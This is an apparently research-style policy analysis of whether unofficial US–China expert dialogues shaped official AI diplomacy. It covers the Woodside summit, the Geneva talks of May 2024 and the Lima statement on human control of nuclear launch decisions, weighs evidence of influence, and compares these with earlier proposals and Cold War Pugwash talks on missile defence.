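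The Pentagon meetings make it easy to believe that officials hear about unofficial talks, but they are weaker evidence that the talks influenced any of the three government outcomes. The meetings took place too late to affect Woodside. The Thailand talks ran at about the same time as the Geneva meeting, so a debriefing afterwards could not have helped the American delegation there. A debriefing in the early summer could have reached the people preparing for Lima, but the group went to Thailand to finish its standards for testing weapons, and the relevant negotiator worked for Sullivan at the White House. To influence the nuclear sentence, the Pentagon officials would have had to hear something about nuclear decisions in a conversation about testing and then pass it on to the White House.

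A meeting with officials beforehand also does not show which way the ideas went. The American participants may have explained what they hoped to achieve, or the officials may have told them what the Pentagon wanted to learn from the Chinese, and probably both happened.

The careers of the participants raise a similar difficulty. Kahl is the obvious link between the Biden administration and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but he moved from government to the dialogue, so he arrived knowing well what the administration already thought. He told the Brookings webinar in January 2025 that he had headed the American delegation "for the past couple of years". He could also have told former colleagues what the Chinese had said, and they would have had good reason to listen, but he did not mention doing so when he expressed pride that the presidents had endorsed the principle.

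Hass and R. David Edelman had also worked in government before the dialogue. On the Brookings podcast in 2026, Edelman said that Hass had more or less run an earlier state visit by Xi to the United States. Hass therefore knows how officials prepare for a presidential meeting and what sort of paper they need. Hass said that he had met scepticism about unofficial (Track II) talks both in government and after leaving it. Edelman replied that they were a source of better ideas, though he did not think they could ever claim more access than official talks.

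Stronger evidence of transfer would be a participant in the dialogue who later joined the administration and worked on the agreements. Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, reportedly held a post at Brookings before he joined Biden's staff. That does not show that he took part in the dialogue, because Brookings employs many people who have nothing to do with it. Hass and Kahl do not mention him in their article, and Kahl did not name him when he introduced the project at the webinar. A former job at Brookings would have made it easy for Chhabra to ask what the experts had learned, but it does not show that he did.

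### The Chinese side

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who led the Chinese team, chaired CISS when the dialogue began. Her former ministry later published both Chinese accounts of the Lima statement. CISS also had another route to officials through its reports to government departments, but Xiao and Zhu did not say which departments received them or what they contained.

The dialogue's role depends on whether Chinese officials had told Fu's team that it could agree to human control of nuclear decisions. If they had, the team's agreement would have given Washington valuable information about Beijing's position, but Beijing would already have made up its mind, so the dialogue would not have persuaded it. If the team was speaking only for itself, its report might have influenced Chinese officials, but the Americans would have learned much less about what the government would do.

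People who claim influence usually assume that the Chinese team was close enough to the government to be informative and independent enough to change its position. A former vice foreign minister could form her own view and persuade her old colleagues to adopt it. But her connections alone don't show that she did, and no Chinese participant has described such a conversation.

### A footnote from 2021

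For the official AI dialogue, the most useful document supporting the case that unofficial talks mattered is a 2021 report by NSCAI. NSCAI reported "increasing evidence" that China was interested in formal talks with the United States about military AI, and recommended using that interest to set up a government dialogue. In a footnote, it cited Chinese experts' active participation over the previous year in several Track II dialogues with Americans on the safety of military AI, which it described as "potentially signaling a desire" for the two governments to talk.

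The footnote is stronger evidence than the recollections in several respects. The commission wrote it well before Woodside, when there was no agreement to take credit for, and was advising the government rather than trying to impress a funder. It took the experts' meetings as a sign of what Beijing wanted and based a recommendation partly on them. This is close to influencing policy by giving officials confidence.

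The footnote still doesn't show that the unofficial talks put AI on the Woodside agenda. The commission had in mind a dialogue among diplomats, soldiers and security officials about how AI might cause or worsen a crisis, while Biden and Xi announced talks about the risks of advanced AI. The commission could only make recommendations, and more than two years passed between its report and the summit. In that time ChatGPT appeared, and heads of government around the world became interested in AI without any help from Track II. The footnote makes the claim about Woodside more credible, but the claim still needs evidence that the officials who prepared the summit were relying on similar signs in 2023.

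The same chapter slightly weakens the claim about Lima. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been going for more than a year when the commission reported, yet the commission wrote that it was "unclear if Russia and China share the same strategic concerns" about keeping machines from authorising nuclear use. Either the experts had not yet reached their understanding on the subject, or the commission had not heard of that understanding, even though it followed such talks closely enough to cite them.

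### Experts who already knew the policy

The commission's doubt matters because the experts may have reached their understanding only after the 2022 posture review. If so, the American team was asking the Chinese team to agree with existing American policy, and the principle's appearance in Lima could be explained without the talks.

Official material certainly reached the dialogue through the glossary, which, as Brookings explained, started from the governments' own published definitions. Any later resemblance between the experts' work and a government statement would therefore come partly from the official language the experts started with.

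Edelman compared Track II with a United Nations group of experts on cybersecurity in which he had taken part. According to the transcript published by Brookings, he said the members of such groups "try their best to anticipate where policy is going" and then work out common understandings, which governments can pick up or ignore. He meant this as praise, but it makes influence hard to prove. If experts are good at guessing what their governments will soon be willing to say, their statements will regularly come before similar official ones, even if no official instructs them or reads their work.

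In its summary of the same podcast, Brookings claims that the dialogue has been able to explore new issues before governments had fully developed their positions. On human control of nuclear weapons, this may be true of China, which had taken no public position before Lima. It is much harder to believe of the United States, whose position was public by 2022. If the experts contributed anything, it was therefore much more likely to be information about China than an idea for Washington.

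Since Lima, ideas have clearly passed from governments to experts. Sun Chenghao of CISS now takes the presidents' statement as his starting point. According to the newsletter article *China, US launch AI dialogue*, he has proposed extending the consensus on human control to other nuclear powers, including Britain, which had already promised more than that in 2022. Sun's proposal came after the Lima statement, so it was not the source. The experts' understanding of April 2024 may similarly have drawn on the American policy of 2022, but nobody has said when the experts reached that understanding.

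### What would settle the question

Two dates would help show whether the wording came from the dialogue. The first is the date of the round at which the Brookings and CISS teams agreed about nuclear weapons, which their notes presumably record. If that round took place before 2022, the American experts were not repeating the posture review, although they could still have been following the commission. The second is the date of the first official draft limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Sullivan's staff wrote one before anybody had told them about the experts' understanding, they did not get the wording from the dialogue.

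Dates could rule out influence more easily than prove it. Proving it would take something like a memo to Sullivan from before the summit, citing the experts' understanding as a reason to think Beijing would accept the shorter sentence. Testimony from whoever drafted the sentence for him would be nearly as good, if it covered where the shorter version came from and whether the dialogue had made it seem worth trying. Kahl could say whether he told anyone in the administration what the Chinese team had agreed to, and when.

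The person to ask in Beijing is the official who received the reports from CISS. Fu Ying should know who that was. If that official said a report had changed the advice given to Xi, that would be much stronger evidence than any similarity between the two sentences.

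## How the Geneva meeting was prepared and what happened there

Because no memos or testimony from officials are available, the Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024 is the best test of the claim that unofficial talks helped prepare the official ones. If the experts had prepared the two governments well, the delegations should have arrived with similar ideas about what to discuss. The governments' public statements in the days before the meeting suggested that their ideas differed.

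### From the promise to the meeting

The Geneva meeting took place six months after the Woodside summit. Sullivan and Wang Yi met in Bangkok in January 2024 and agreed to hold a first meeting, according to Sun and Liu's *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (2024). The governments then seem to have done little to decide its purpose. As late as 27 April, CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) reported little progress in defining the group that Biden and Xi had promised. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) mentions months of preparation but places them before the Woodside summit, so if both accounts are right, officials put more work into agreeing to talk than into preparing for the Geneva meeting.

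On 26 April in Beijing, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang announced the meeting. The announcement was a small part of a visit that covered many issues. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach five-point consensus at Beijing meeting* (2024) lists the AI talks in the third of five points, alongside consultations on maritime affairs, the Asia-Pacific and consular matters. The US State Department's (2024) list of the issues Blinken raised began with Chinese support for Russia's defence industry, followed by Taiwan and the South China Sea. Blinken said the AI talks would take place in the coming weeks, and the delegations met 18 days later.

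China's main complaint, about American technology restrictions, was already public before the Geneva meeting. The Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue ‘in the coming weeks’* reports that Blinken dismissed Chinese criticism of the restrictions during the visit. He told NPR that most chips were still available to China and that the United States restricted only the most sensitive technology. The meeting's planners could have guessed that the Chinese delegation would raise the subject again.

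### Who went to Geneva

Two technology policy officials led the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technologies. The White House named them the day before the meeting in its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Commerce Department, which runs the export controls that China objected to, also sent officials.

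Their Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania and handled relations with the United States as a whole. He briefed reporters on the visit at which Blinken and Wang announced the AI talks (CCTV+, *China-Blinken Visit/Briefing*, 2024).

Yang brought officials from more bodies than the Americans did. The White House said they came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. The Chinese government gave the same list, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated.

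Neither government listed a defence body such as the Pentagon, China's defence ministry or the People's Liberation Army. The US Energy Department, whose laboratories design American nuclear warheads, was not listed either. Within the State Department, Center dealt with technology, while Paul Dean, who had publicly asked China for a promise on nuclear weapons twelve days before the meeting, worked in the arms control bureau. A month after the meeting, China-US Focus mentioned defence departments only as possible participants in future rounds.

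The Brookings–Tsinghua and Thailand groups had been discussing weapons, but the governments had not chosen their Geneva delegations for that discussion, so much of what the experts in those groups had learned about each other would have been of little use there.

### What each side came to say

American officials played down expectations in a briefing for reporters the Friday before the meeting. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) quotes one who said the talks would focus on risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and would not aim at "any particular deliverables". The officials ruled out joint research on frontier AI and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". Keaten's *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that they planned to describe American AI companies' voluntary commitments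 and the government's required safety tests. It also reports that the topics listed by the Chinese foreign ministry included AI's technological risks and global governance.

The announced agendas therefore overlapped on little besides risk. China-US Focus reports that in Geneva the Chinese delegation tried to get the United States to reverse its tightening limits on technology transfers and proposed joint AI research projects. American officials had just publicly refused both. The Chinese delegates almost certainly understood the American position and probably wanted to put their objection on record. They also had a new reason to object. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) cites a Reuters report from earlier that month that the Biden administration was considering restrictions on access to the most advanced AI models.

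The two governments issued no joint statement. Each published its own summary the next day, which included its own complaint but not the other's. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" ("candid" is diplomats' usual word for open disagreement) and said the United States had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". The Chinese foreign ministry, in Geopolitechs' translation, said China had "expressed a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure.

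Keaten and Chan (2024) point out in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the White House never explained what misuse it meant. They mention China's digital surveillance system as background. It is at least as likely that the White House meant military use, because an American official had said before the meeting that the delegation would raise concerns about the Chinese military's growing focus on AI, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*.

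The summaries also differ on who should make the rules. China wanted the United Nations to lead, and Keaten and Chan note that this could sideline the United States. The White House wrote of building "global consensus" on safe and trustworthy AI and did not mention the UN. The summaries had little in common. China said both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks, and that both would carry out what their presidents had agreed. The White House affirmed the need for open lines of communication. Neither government gave a date for another meeting.

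According to the Chinese summary, the two sides also discussed each side's own concerns (*gezi guanqie*). The English translation, "other issues of mutual concern", could be misread as meaning concerns they shared. An American official had similarly described the meeting beforehand as a chance to communicate "respective areas of concern". Both governments seem to have planned to exchange complaints as well as discuss risk.

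### What the experts had proposed

In January, Ryan Hass and Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, had warned in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* that without common objectives the governments might create "another forum for ritual airing of grievances". They noticed that the White House described the Woodside agreement as a promise to discuss the risks of advanced AI, while Xinhua described it as a promise to establish a dialogue on AI. Since "AI" could cover anything from self-driving cars to ChatGPT, they wanted officials to choose a few specific problems. They advised both governments to keep export controls and China's domestic surveillance out of the talks, because arguing about either would achieve nothing.

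Hass and Colin Kahl made a second set of suggestions in their Brookings article on 5 April, three weeks before Blinken and Wang announced the meeting. In posts on X, which the blog Afternoon Tea For You (2024) reproduced, Hass said they had written the article "to support planning" for the official talks. He also said the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings were meant to help "lay the groundwork" for the governments to launch direct talks on AI in national security, a bolder description of their purpose than the article gave.

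| Subject | Webster and Hass, January 2024 | Hass and Kahl, April 2024 | The governments' summaries of Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Recommended as an early win | Reported as an understanding between the experts, but not listed as a topic for officials | Absent |
| Other military uses of AI | Recommended, with common expectations about testing | Recommended, with a focus on unintended escalation | Absent, unless "misuse" refers to it |
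| AI-aided cyberattacks on infrastructure and release of pathogens | Absent | Recommended | Only "risk" in general |
| Deepfakes and the labelling of AI output | Recommended | Recommended | Absent |
| Sharing data on climate and disease | Recommended | Absent | Absent |
| American export controls | Advised against | Absent | Raised by China |
| The role of the United Nations | Absent | Absent | Raised by China |

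The match is poor, but the summaries are only a few paragraphs long, and the delegations may have discussed pathogens or cyberattacks under the heading of risk. Sullivan later wrote that the two sides identified "critical areas of risk that required further work", but he did not name them. The topics the Chinese government chose to publicise are better evidence, because they include export controls, which Webster and Hass had most clearly advised both sides to avoid.

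Webster and Hass recommended the nuclear understanding in the first row of the table ten months before the presidents adopted something very like it in Lima. In *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (Axios, February 2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also suggested opening the official talks with such a commitment, because it was "not a huge sacrifice" but would be a meaningful symbol. By spring, American officials could have found the proposal in several places outside the government as well as in their own policy, but the two governments do not seem to have used it in Geneva.

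### Whether Geneva led to Lima

Some later accounts attribute the Lima statement to the Geneva talks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), for example, describes the outcomes of the talks as modest and the presidents' agreement on nuclear weapons as the most significant advance.

News reports from Lima contradict this reading. ThePrint reported that the Geneva talks "are not believed to have touched on nuclear weapons decision-making". Dawn published almost the same sentence, so both reports probably share a source, and neither identifies who believed this. Other evidence supports them, however. Before the meeting, American officials would not say that nuclear weapons were a priority, and one expected only a discussion of "the full range of risks", according to CNBC Africa's *UPDATE 1-US, China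 meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. A week after the meeting, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, still treated human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for future talks. Neither government had listed a department that handles such weapons.

An analyst quoted by the South China Morning Post (2024) on the day of the meeting did not expect much discussion of military AI. He said China's policy community supported keeping humans in the loop and limiting AI in nuclear systems, but the topic was "politically unappealing" to the leadership. If he was right, American experts could have understood their Chinese counterparts correctly and still misled Washington about what Xi would accept. The officials in Geneva, whom RSIS calls mid-level, were also too junior to change the leadership's mind.

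The Geneva meeting may still have been indirectly connected to the nuclear statement. Chhabra worked for Sullivan at the NSC. Wang directed the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, according to the US State Department, and its office sent officials to Geneva. Sullivan and Wang, who probably settled the nuclear sentence, therefore both had staff at the meeting who could have reported on how the other government handled a discussion of AI.

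This deserves little weight, because Sullivan and Wang met for many hours and did not need reports from Geneva to learn what the other thought. The negotiation Sullivan describes had also begun at least six months before the Geneva meeting. He presents Geneva as a separate meeting and does not say that it contributed to the sentence on human control.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that each government had its own reasons to keep humans in control, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. If so, a technical meeting might have had little to add, because officials of Chhabra's and Yang's rank could not choose when their presidents would speak. The Geneva meeting and the Lima statement both followed from Woodside, but there is no good evidence that the Geneva meeting led to the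 Lima statement.

### Later verdicts on the meeting

Hass has given the harshest assessment of the meeting, calling it "shambolic" because the two sides arrived unprepared and with different expectations. On the Brookings podcast, he proposed that officials agree on an agenda before they meet. The announcements before Geneva support his description of the problem, but they give less support to his remedy, because the Chinese delegation raised export controls even after the Americans had publicly refused to negotiate over them. More preparation might have shortened the argument about the controls or led the two sides to postpone the meeting, but Beijing would still have cared about chips.

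Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames the problem on the people each side sent. He says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI in detail, while China brought foreign-policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. He adds that in 2024 Washington rejected the idea of trading chips for safety commitments, so he seems to think somebody proposed it.

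The list of agencies makes Singer's contrast look too simple. China also sent officials from its ministries of science and industry and from its internet regulator, which all deal with technology, and the American leaders were policy officials rather than AI researchers. But the list does not name most of the individuals, and a science ministry can send someone who handles foreign relations. Singer's account fits with Yang's position as co-chair and with four attendees' recollection in the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation turned quickly to export controls. He is probably right about what the Chinese wanted, though the evidence for his description of the delegation's members is less clear.

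MacCarthy and Schonander also call the meeting a "mismatch" between technical and political delegations. They say it focused on military applications of AI, which fits poorly with the governments' summaries and the absence of the defence departments. The closest support comes from Nextgov, which reported before the meeting that delegates would discuss the military and national security roles of AI. The Americans may have raised that subject, but it was not necessarily the focus of the meeting.

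Sullivan concedes that the session produced no significant results but thinks holding it was an important step. He was responsible for the policy, so one would expect him to judge it less harshly than Hass does. Still, his standard is closer to the one American officials had set in public, since they had promised only an exchange of views. Singer faults the meeting because it "failed to deliver meaningful progress", a goal its organisers had disclaimed. Hass's complaint is more serious, because even an exchange of views works badly when the two sides want to talk about different things.

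These critics all write from the American side. Chinese commentators quoted by the Global Times saw export controls as central to the relationship and did not think their delegation had strayed from the subject. Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University said the delegates had rightly pointed out "inappropriate actions" by the United States. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, and the experts it quotes could be expected to defend the delegation. But if Washington was restricting Chinese AI on security grounds, Beijing could fairly regard the restrictions as part of any discussion of AI and security.

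Sun and Zhang (2024) were more favourable to the meeting itself. Two weeks afterwards, in *Keeping the genie bottled*, they called it a key measure for maintaining communication and controlling risks, and urged the governments to make such dialogue regular. Sun Chenghao works at CISS, so the Chinese and American institutes behind the unofficial dialogue have published very different assessments of the official one. However, Sun was writing in a state newspaper, while Hass was speaking two years later with no official relationship to protect.

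### How much groundwork the experts could lay

Unofficial talks may have helped bring about the Geneva meeting by making one seem possible before Woodside, but everyone known to have arranged it afterwards was an official. Preparing for the meeting was a separate task, in which the two foreign ministries had to agree on a list of topics, choose matching delegations and find out which complaints each side planned to raise. The record of Geneva contains almost no evidence that the experts' work affected these preparations.

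Defenders of Track II can reply that unofficial participants have no power to set an official agenda. R. David Edelman, Hass's colleague in the dialogue, says that such talks explore ideas rather than policies and that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. On this view, Webster, Hass and Kahl did what outsiders can do by publishing sensible advice in time. Officials did not follow it, so it would be unfair to blame the three for a meeting they did not organise.

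That reply is convincing, but it limits the credit the experts can claim. If officials could ignore published advice in May, a resemblance between that advice and the presidents' statement in November does not show that they had started to follow it.

Hass says people should judge the official talks with his own dialogue's uneven record in mind. Its progress has been "very jagged", he says, and some meetings seemed to achieve nothing. The experts had met nine times by February 2024 and published nothing in the early rounds. According to DefenseScoop, the series that later met in Thailand had taken up AI about two years before 2020 or so, when its members were still working out that the Americans might say "system" where the Chinese said "platform". By contrast, the officials in Geneva had one day, and reporters were waiting to hear what they had achieved.

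## Unofficial proposals that governments took up and those they left

American and Chinese experts made many suggestions to their governments before November 2024, including human control of nuclear weapons. Nobody can say for certain whether Biden and Xi would have made the Lima statement if the experts had never met, but what happened to the other suggestions offers some evidence. If unofficial talks strongly influenced the two governments, both governments would probably have adopted other suggestions too. Adopting an idea that neither government already had would be better evidence of that influence.

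### Five proposals

The dialogue series that later met in Thailand was working on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons around 2020. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct for AI-enabled military systems* came out of consultations, probably part of the same series, that were meant to find out what limits the countries most advanced in such weapons might accept. By the end of 2024, the US and China had not announced a joint code based on the resulting draft or any other.

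The two governments had already joined 96 other countries in 2019 in adopting general guidelines that keep humans responsible for the use of autonomous weapons, according to the South China Morning Post. A month after the Woodside summit, Guangyu Qiao-Franco, who studies politics and AI at Radboud University, told the newspaper it was unclear whether the two countries could go any further. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had tried to go further in their early rounds by discussing which targets should be off limits to AI weapons, the newspaper reported. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) called for common norms after the first three rounds, but the governments had reached no agreement on off-limits targets by the end of 2024.

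| Proposal | Stage the experts had reached | What the two governments had announced together by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Common understanding, published in April 2024 | The Lima statement |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | Draft code, in preparation around 2020 | No joint code |
| Standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents | Paper finished in December 2024 | No joint standards |
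| Shared glossary of AI terms | Published in August or September 2024 | No official glossary |
| Limits on cyber operations against nuclear command systems | Joint study, published in April 2021 | No limits |

The testing standards and the glossary are poor comparisons. The experts finished the standards after Lima, so the presidents could not have adopted them there. The glossary came out only two or three months before the summit, and Brookings had described it as a contribution to public knowledge, which officials could use without endorsing. The governments had much longer to consider the code of conduct and the limits on cyber operations. The cyber proposal is also closest in subject to the Lima statement, since both deal with how a nuclear war might start by mistake.

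### A promise not to hack nuclear command systems

In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies began a joint study of cyber operations against nuclear command and control. Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021) published the results in English and Chinese as *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*. They were worried about situations such as a crisis in which technicians discover that a foreign government has broken into their country's missile-warning network. The intruders may only be watching for signs that the country is about to strike, but they could use the same access to disable the network, and the technicians cannot tell which they intend. Leaders who assume the worst may feel pressure to use their nuclear weapons while they can still transmit the order.

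The danger grows when the same satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A country might attack a satellite to win a conventional battle, and its enemy might mistake this for an attack on its nuclear forces. A third country could also break into these systems and pose as China or the United States.

Perkovich and his colleagues explored a formal promise by both countries not to break into the core of each other's nuclear command systems. The governments could agree on a general description of what was off limits, or each could give the other a list. If they thought even a list revealed too much, a country that found an intruder in an important system could tell the suspected government, which would be expected to withdraw. The study also suggested that only senior leaders should authorise cyber operations against nuclear command systems, and that both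 countries should spare certain satellites and control hackers working on their behalf or from their territory.

The participants were well connected. The Americans consulted Robert Schmidle, a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command. The Chinese consulted researchers from the military's National Defense University and from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons. Both teams also spoke to people then in government. Lu Chuanying, who took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua war games, was on the Chinese team.

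But the two sides disagreed on the main idea, a ban on intrusions. The Chinese participants generally welcomed it because they thought the United States was able and willing to break into China's systems, and they doubted that China could break into American systems as effectively. China would therefore have given up little under a ban. The American experts thought it would weaken deterrence. They assumed that China would start any war and wanted the United States to keep its cyber options for limiting China's use of missiles. They also doubted that China would keep such a promise, and neither side could easily verify that the other was keeping it. The Americans suggested that each government instead study the risks in secret and run exercises to see how an operation might go wrong. They were keen on controlling hackers who work for or from a country, but the Chinese doubted that this was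 feasible.

Track II dialogue is meant to sound out both sides, and in this case it showed that even unofficial Americans did not want the promise. Perkovich and colleagues listed several existing channels through which officials could discuss the subject, including a defence hotline and talks between the two militaries' staffs. They concluded that the real difficulty was a lack of political will. Perkovich and Levite (2021), in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, urged each country to act without waiting for the other.

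More than a year after Lima, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that the unofficial dialogue had called for attention to the risks, but "its points were not reflected in US-China policy outcomes" (Jiang 2025, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*). He has taken part in several Track II dialogues himself, so he had some reason to find that they had influence. He credits the promise of human control to "the top leaders" and does not suggest that they got it from experts. He still wants the governments to consider a related promise not to attack AI systems inside each other's nuclear command networks.

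Jiang is writing about joint policy. The teams had pointed out that each country could, in complete secrecy, tighten its own procedures for approving cyber operations, so either government may have followed that advice without outsiders knowing. The promise not to intrude, however, would reassure the other country only if that country heard about it.

### Why human control was the exception

Only one of the five proposals became a joint statement. Washington had already adopted it as policy, and an American official was publicly pressing China to accept it, which casts doubt on the idea that the unofficial talks drove the outcome. The promise not to hack nuclear command systems had support among Chinese experts, but the American participants opposed it for reasons that American officials could be expected to share.

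In the Lima statement, the presidents adopted a broad principle, with none of the definitions, tests or accident procedures on which the weapons experts had spent most of their time. Yet an American participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that his group's "comparative advantage" was getting the Chinese past broad principles and into details.

This pattern favours the view that official diplomacy produced the statement, but US officials' own proposals did not fare much better than the unofficial ones. China had ignored the three they made in November 2023 and stayed out of the US declaration on military AI. Neither Washington's support nor agreement among experts was therefore enough. The proposal on human control had both, and it also required very little of Beijing, which may be the most important difference.

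Unofficial talks could still have played a supporting part. A president has limited time with his Chinese counterpart, so his staff must choose which requests to make. If someone told Sullivan's staff that well-connected Chinese experts had no objection to human control, that was a reason to keep pressing for it when other requests were making no progress. The experts would then have helped an idea that Washington already favoured, and the record of adopted and ignored proposals would be the same. That record is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that the talks gave the governments a new idea than against the claim that they gave officials confidence to pursue an existing one.

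Biden and Xi would probably have made a similar statement without the unofficial talks, since the Americans wanted one and could ask for it themselves. The main reason for doubt is that Lima was the two presidents' last meeting. If the experts' reports saved the negotiators even a few months, there might have been no Biden–Xi statement without them. No official has said that the reports saved time.

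An older series of talks is another reason not to assume that unofficial contact leads to official agreement. *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020) describes 22 Track 1.5 meetings on nuclear policy between Americans and Chinese from 2004 to 2019, on which the Pentagon spent about $5 million. In the same volume, Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, recalls that the Beijing meetings grew from under 30 people to more than 80. China's nuclear missile force began sending officers in 2009, who at first sat in the back row and later gave presentations. The subjects included crisis management and AI's effect on strategic stability.

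Yao considers the series successful because it built consensus and deepened understanding. But the American sponsor ended its support, partly out of frustration that China would not agree to official talks. The meetings ran for 15 years and included far more serving officers than the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is known to have had, yet they did not bring about a regular official dialogue. The Brookings–Tsinghua meetings are therefore unlikely to have brought one about on AI unless the two governments had become more willing to talk.

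### What former officials think is feasible

How useful an expert's good news was to officials depends partly on how far they shared the experts' idea of what was possible. In Kimmel's 2026 survey, seven former officials and six people working on Track II or AI safety gave each of his twelve topics two ratings from 1 to 5. One was for feasibility, meaning the chance that an official AI safety dialogue could make meaningful progress on the topic, and the other was for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

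Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, though the Track II group thought it more urgent. They differed more on feasibility, with the Track II group more optimistic. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance, nuclear risk and using new AI models to help close security holes in open-source software. When Kimmel considered feasibility and value together, nuclear risk still ranked near the top, along with chemical, biological and other weapons threats from AI, biosecurity controls on models, and dangers from terrorists and other non-state actors.

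Experienced negotiators in the survey picked out nuclear risk as one of the few subjects worth trying, which is consistent with the officials' account of Lima. But they answered after Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement on that subject. Knowing that something has happened makes it look feasible, so the survey does not show what officials would have said in 2023.

The sample is also very small. If one of the seven former officials changed a rating from 1 to 5, the group's average for that topic would rise by almost 0.6 points. The same change in the Track II group would raise its average by nearly 0.7. Because Kimmel recruited through his own connections and some referrals, people who think as he does may be overrepresented. The two groups also differed in more than their experience of unofficial talks. People who work on AI safety may rate these topics highly because they know the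 technology better, or because they have chosen to spend their careers on it. The survey gives some reason to think that experts and officials judge China differently, but it cannot establish how large the difference is or which group is right.

### Soviet scientists and missile defence

The best-known success claimed for unofficial talks concerns anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In the early 1960s some American scientists concluded that these defences would make both superpowers less safe. The cheapest way to counter a defence was to build enough warheads to overwhelm it, so the arms race would speed up. A defence would also work better against the few missiles left after a surprise attack than against a full salvo, which would give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis. The scientists made this case to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash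 conferences and in smaller meetings that grew out of them. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites, later reduced to one.

In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani checks each step of the claim that the meetings influenced the treaty. Her main source is Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which is based on Russian archives and interviews. The best evidence is that Soviet participants changed their minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who met him before and after the change thought the meetings had caused it. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel credits two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with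 then helping to persuade their government.

At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist and a military official disagreed about missile defence, and Soviet political leaders noticed. Soviet officials attended a meeting of American and Soviet experts that December. Years later, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, a committee of Soviet scientists recalled in a letter to American colleagues that American physicists had persuaded senior Soviet physicists that such defences were futile.

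Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes a September 1972 draft report to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, kept among Millionshchikov's papers. According to the report, governments had examined several Pugwash proposals and used them in working out treaties. Millionshchikov's list of the resulting agreements includes the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and five others. He was reporting on his own movement's achievements, so the document has some of the same weakness as the claims that Brookings and its funder make about Lima. It is still better evidence than those claims, because he was writing for Soviet superiors who could check with the government, not for the public.

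Historians disagree about how much the scientists mattered. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, credits Pugwash and a smaller study group with a "radical change" in the Soviet leadership's position. Rani finds strong evidence that the meetings changed the scientists' views but only weak evidence that the scientists changed government policy. Few records survive of the advice Soviet leaders received. According to notes of a 1994 conversation with Evangelista, he had found less in the archives than one might hope (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy). Rani thinks it about equally likely that the leaders had already given up on the technology, in which case they would have limited it whatever the scientists said. She still counts the case as a probable success, but she chose it because it looked like one, so it cannot show how often such talks succeed.

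Nothing comparable has become public about Lima. No American has named a Chinese expert who changed his mind about AI and nuclear weapons, and no Chinese participant has published a report to his superiors that credits the talks. The closest parallel is one American's comment to DefenseScoop that an exercise had been an eye-opener for the Chinese, but he named nobody, and the exercise was not about nuclear weapons.

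The experts also had different tasks in the two cases. In the earlier one, they had to persuade Soviet scientists that defences were not good, and the Soviet government had to give up building most of them. There is no sign that Chinese experts ever wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war, so they were useful mainly for learning whether Beijing would publicly reject the idea. Rani found no evidence that Pugwash told either government what the other would accept, so even a firm finding about 1972 would be poor support for the claim about 2024.

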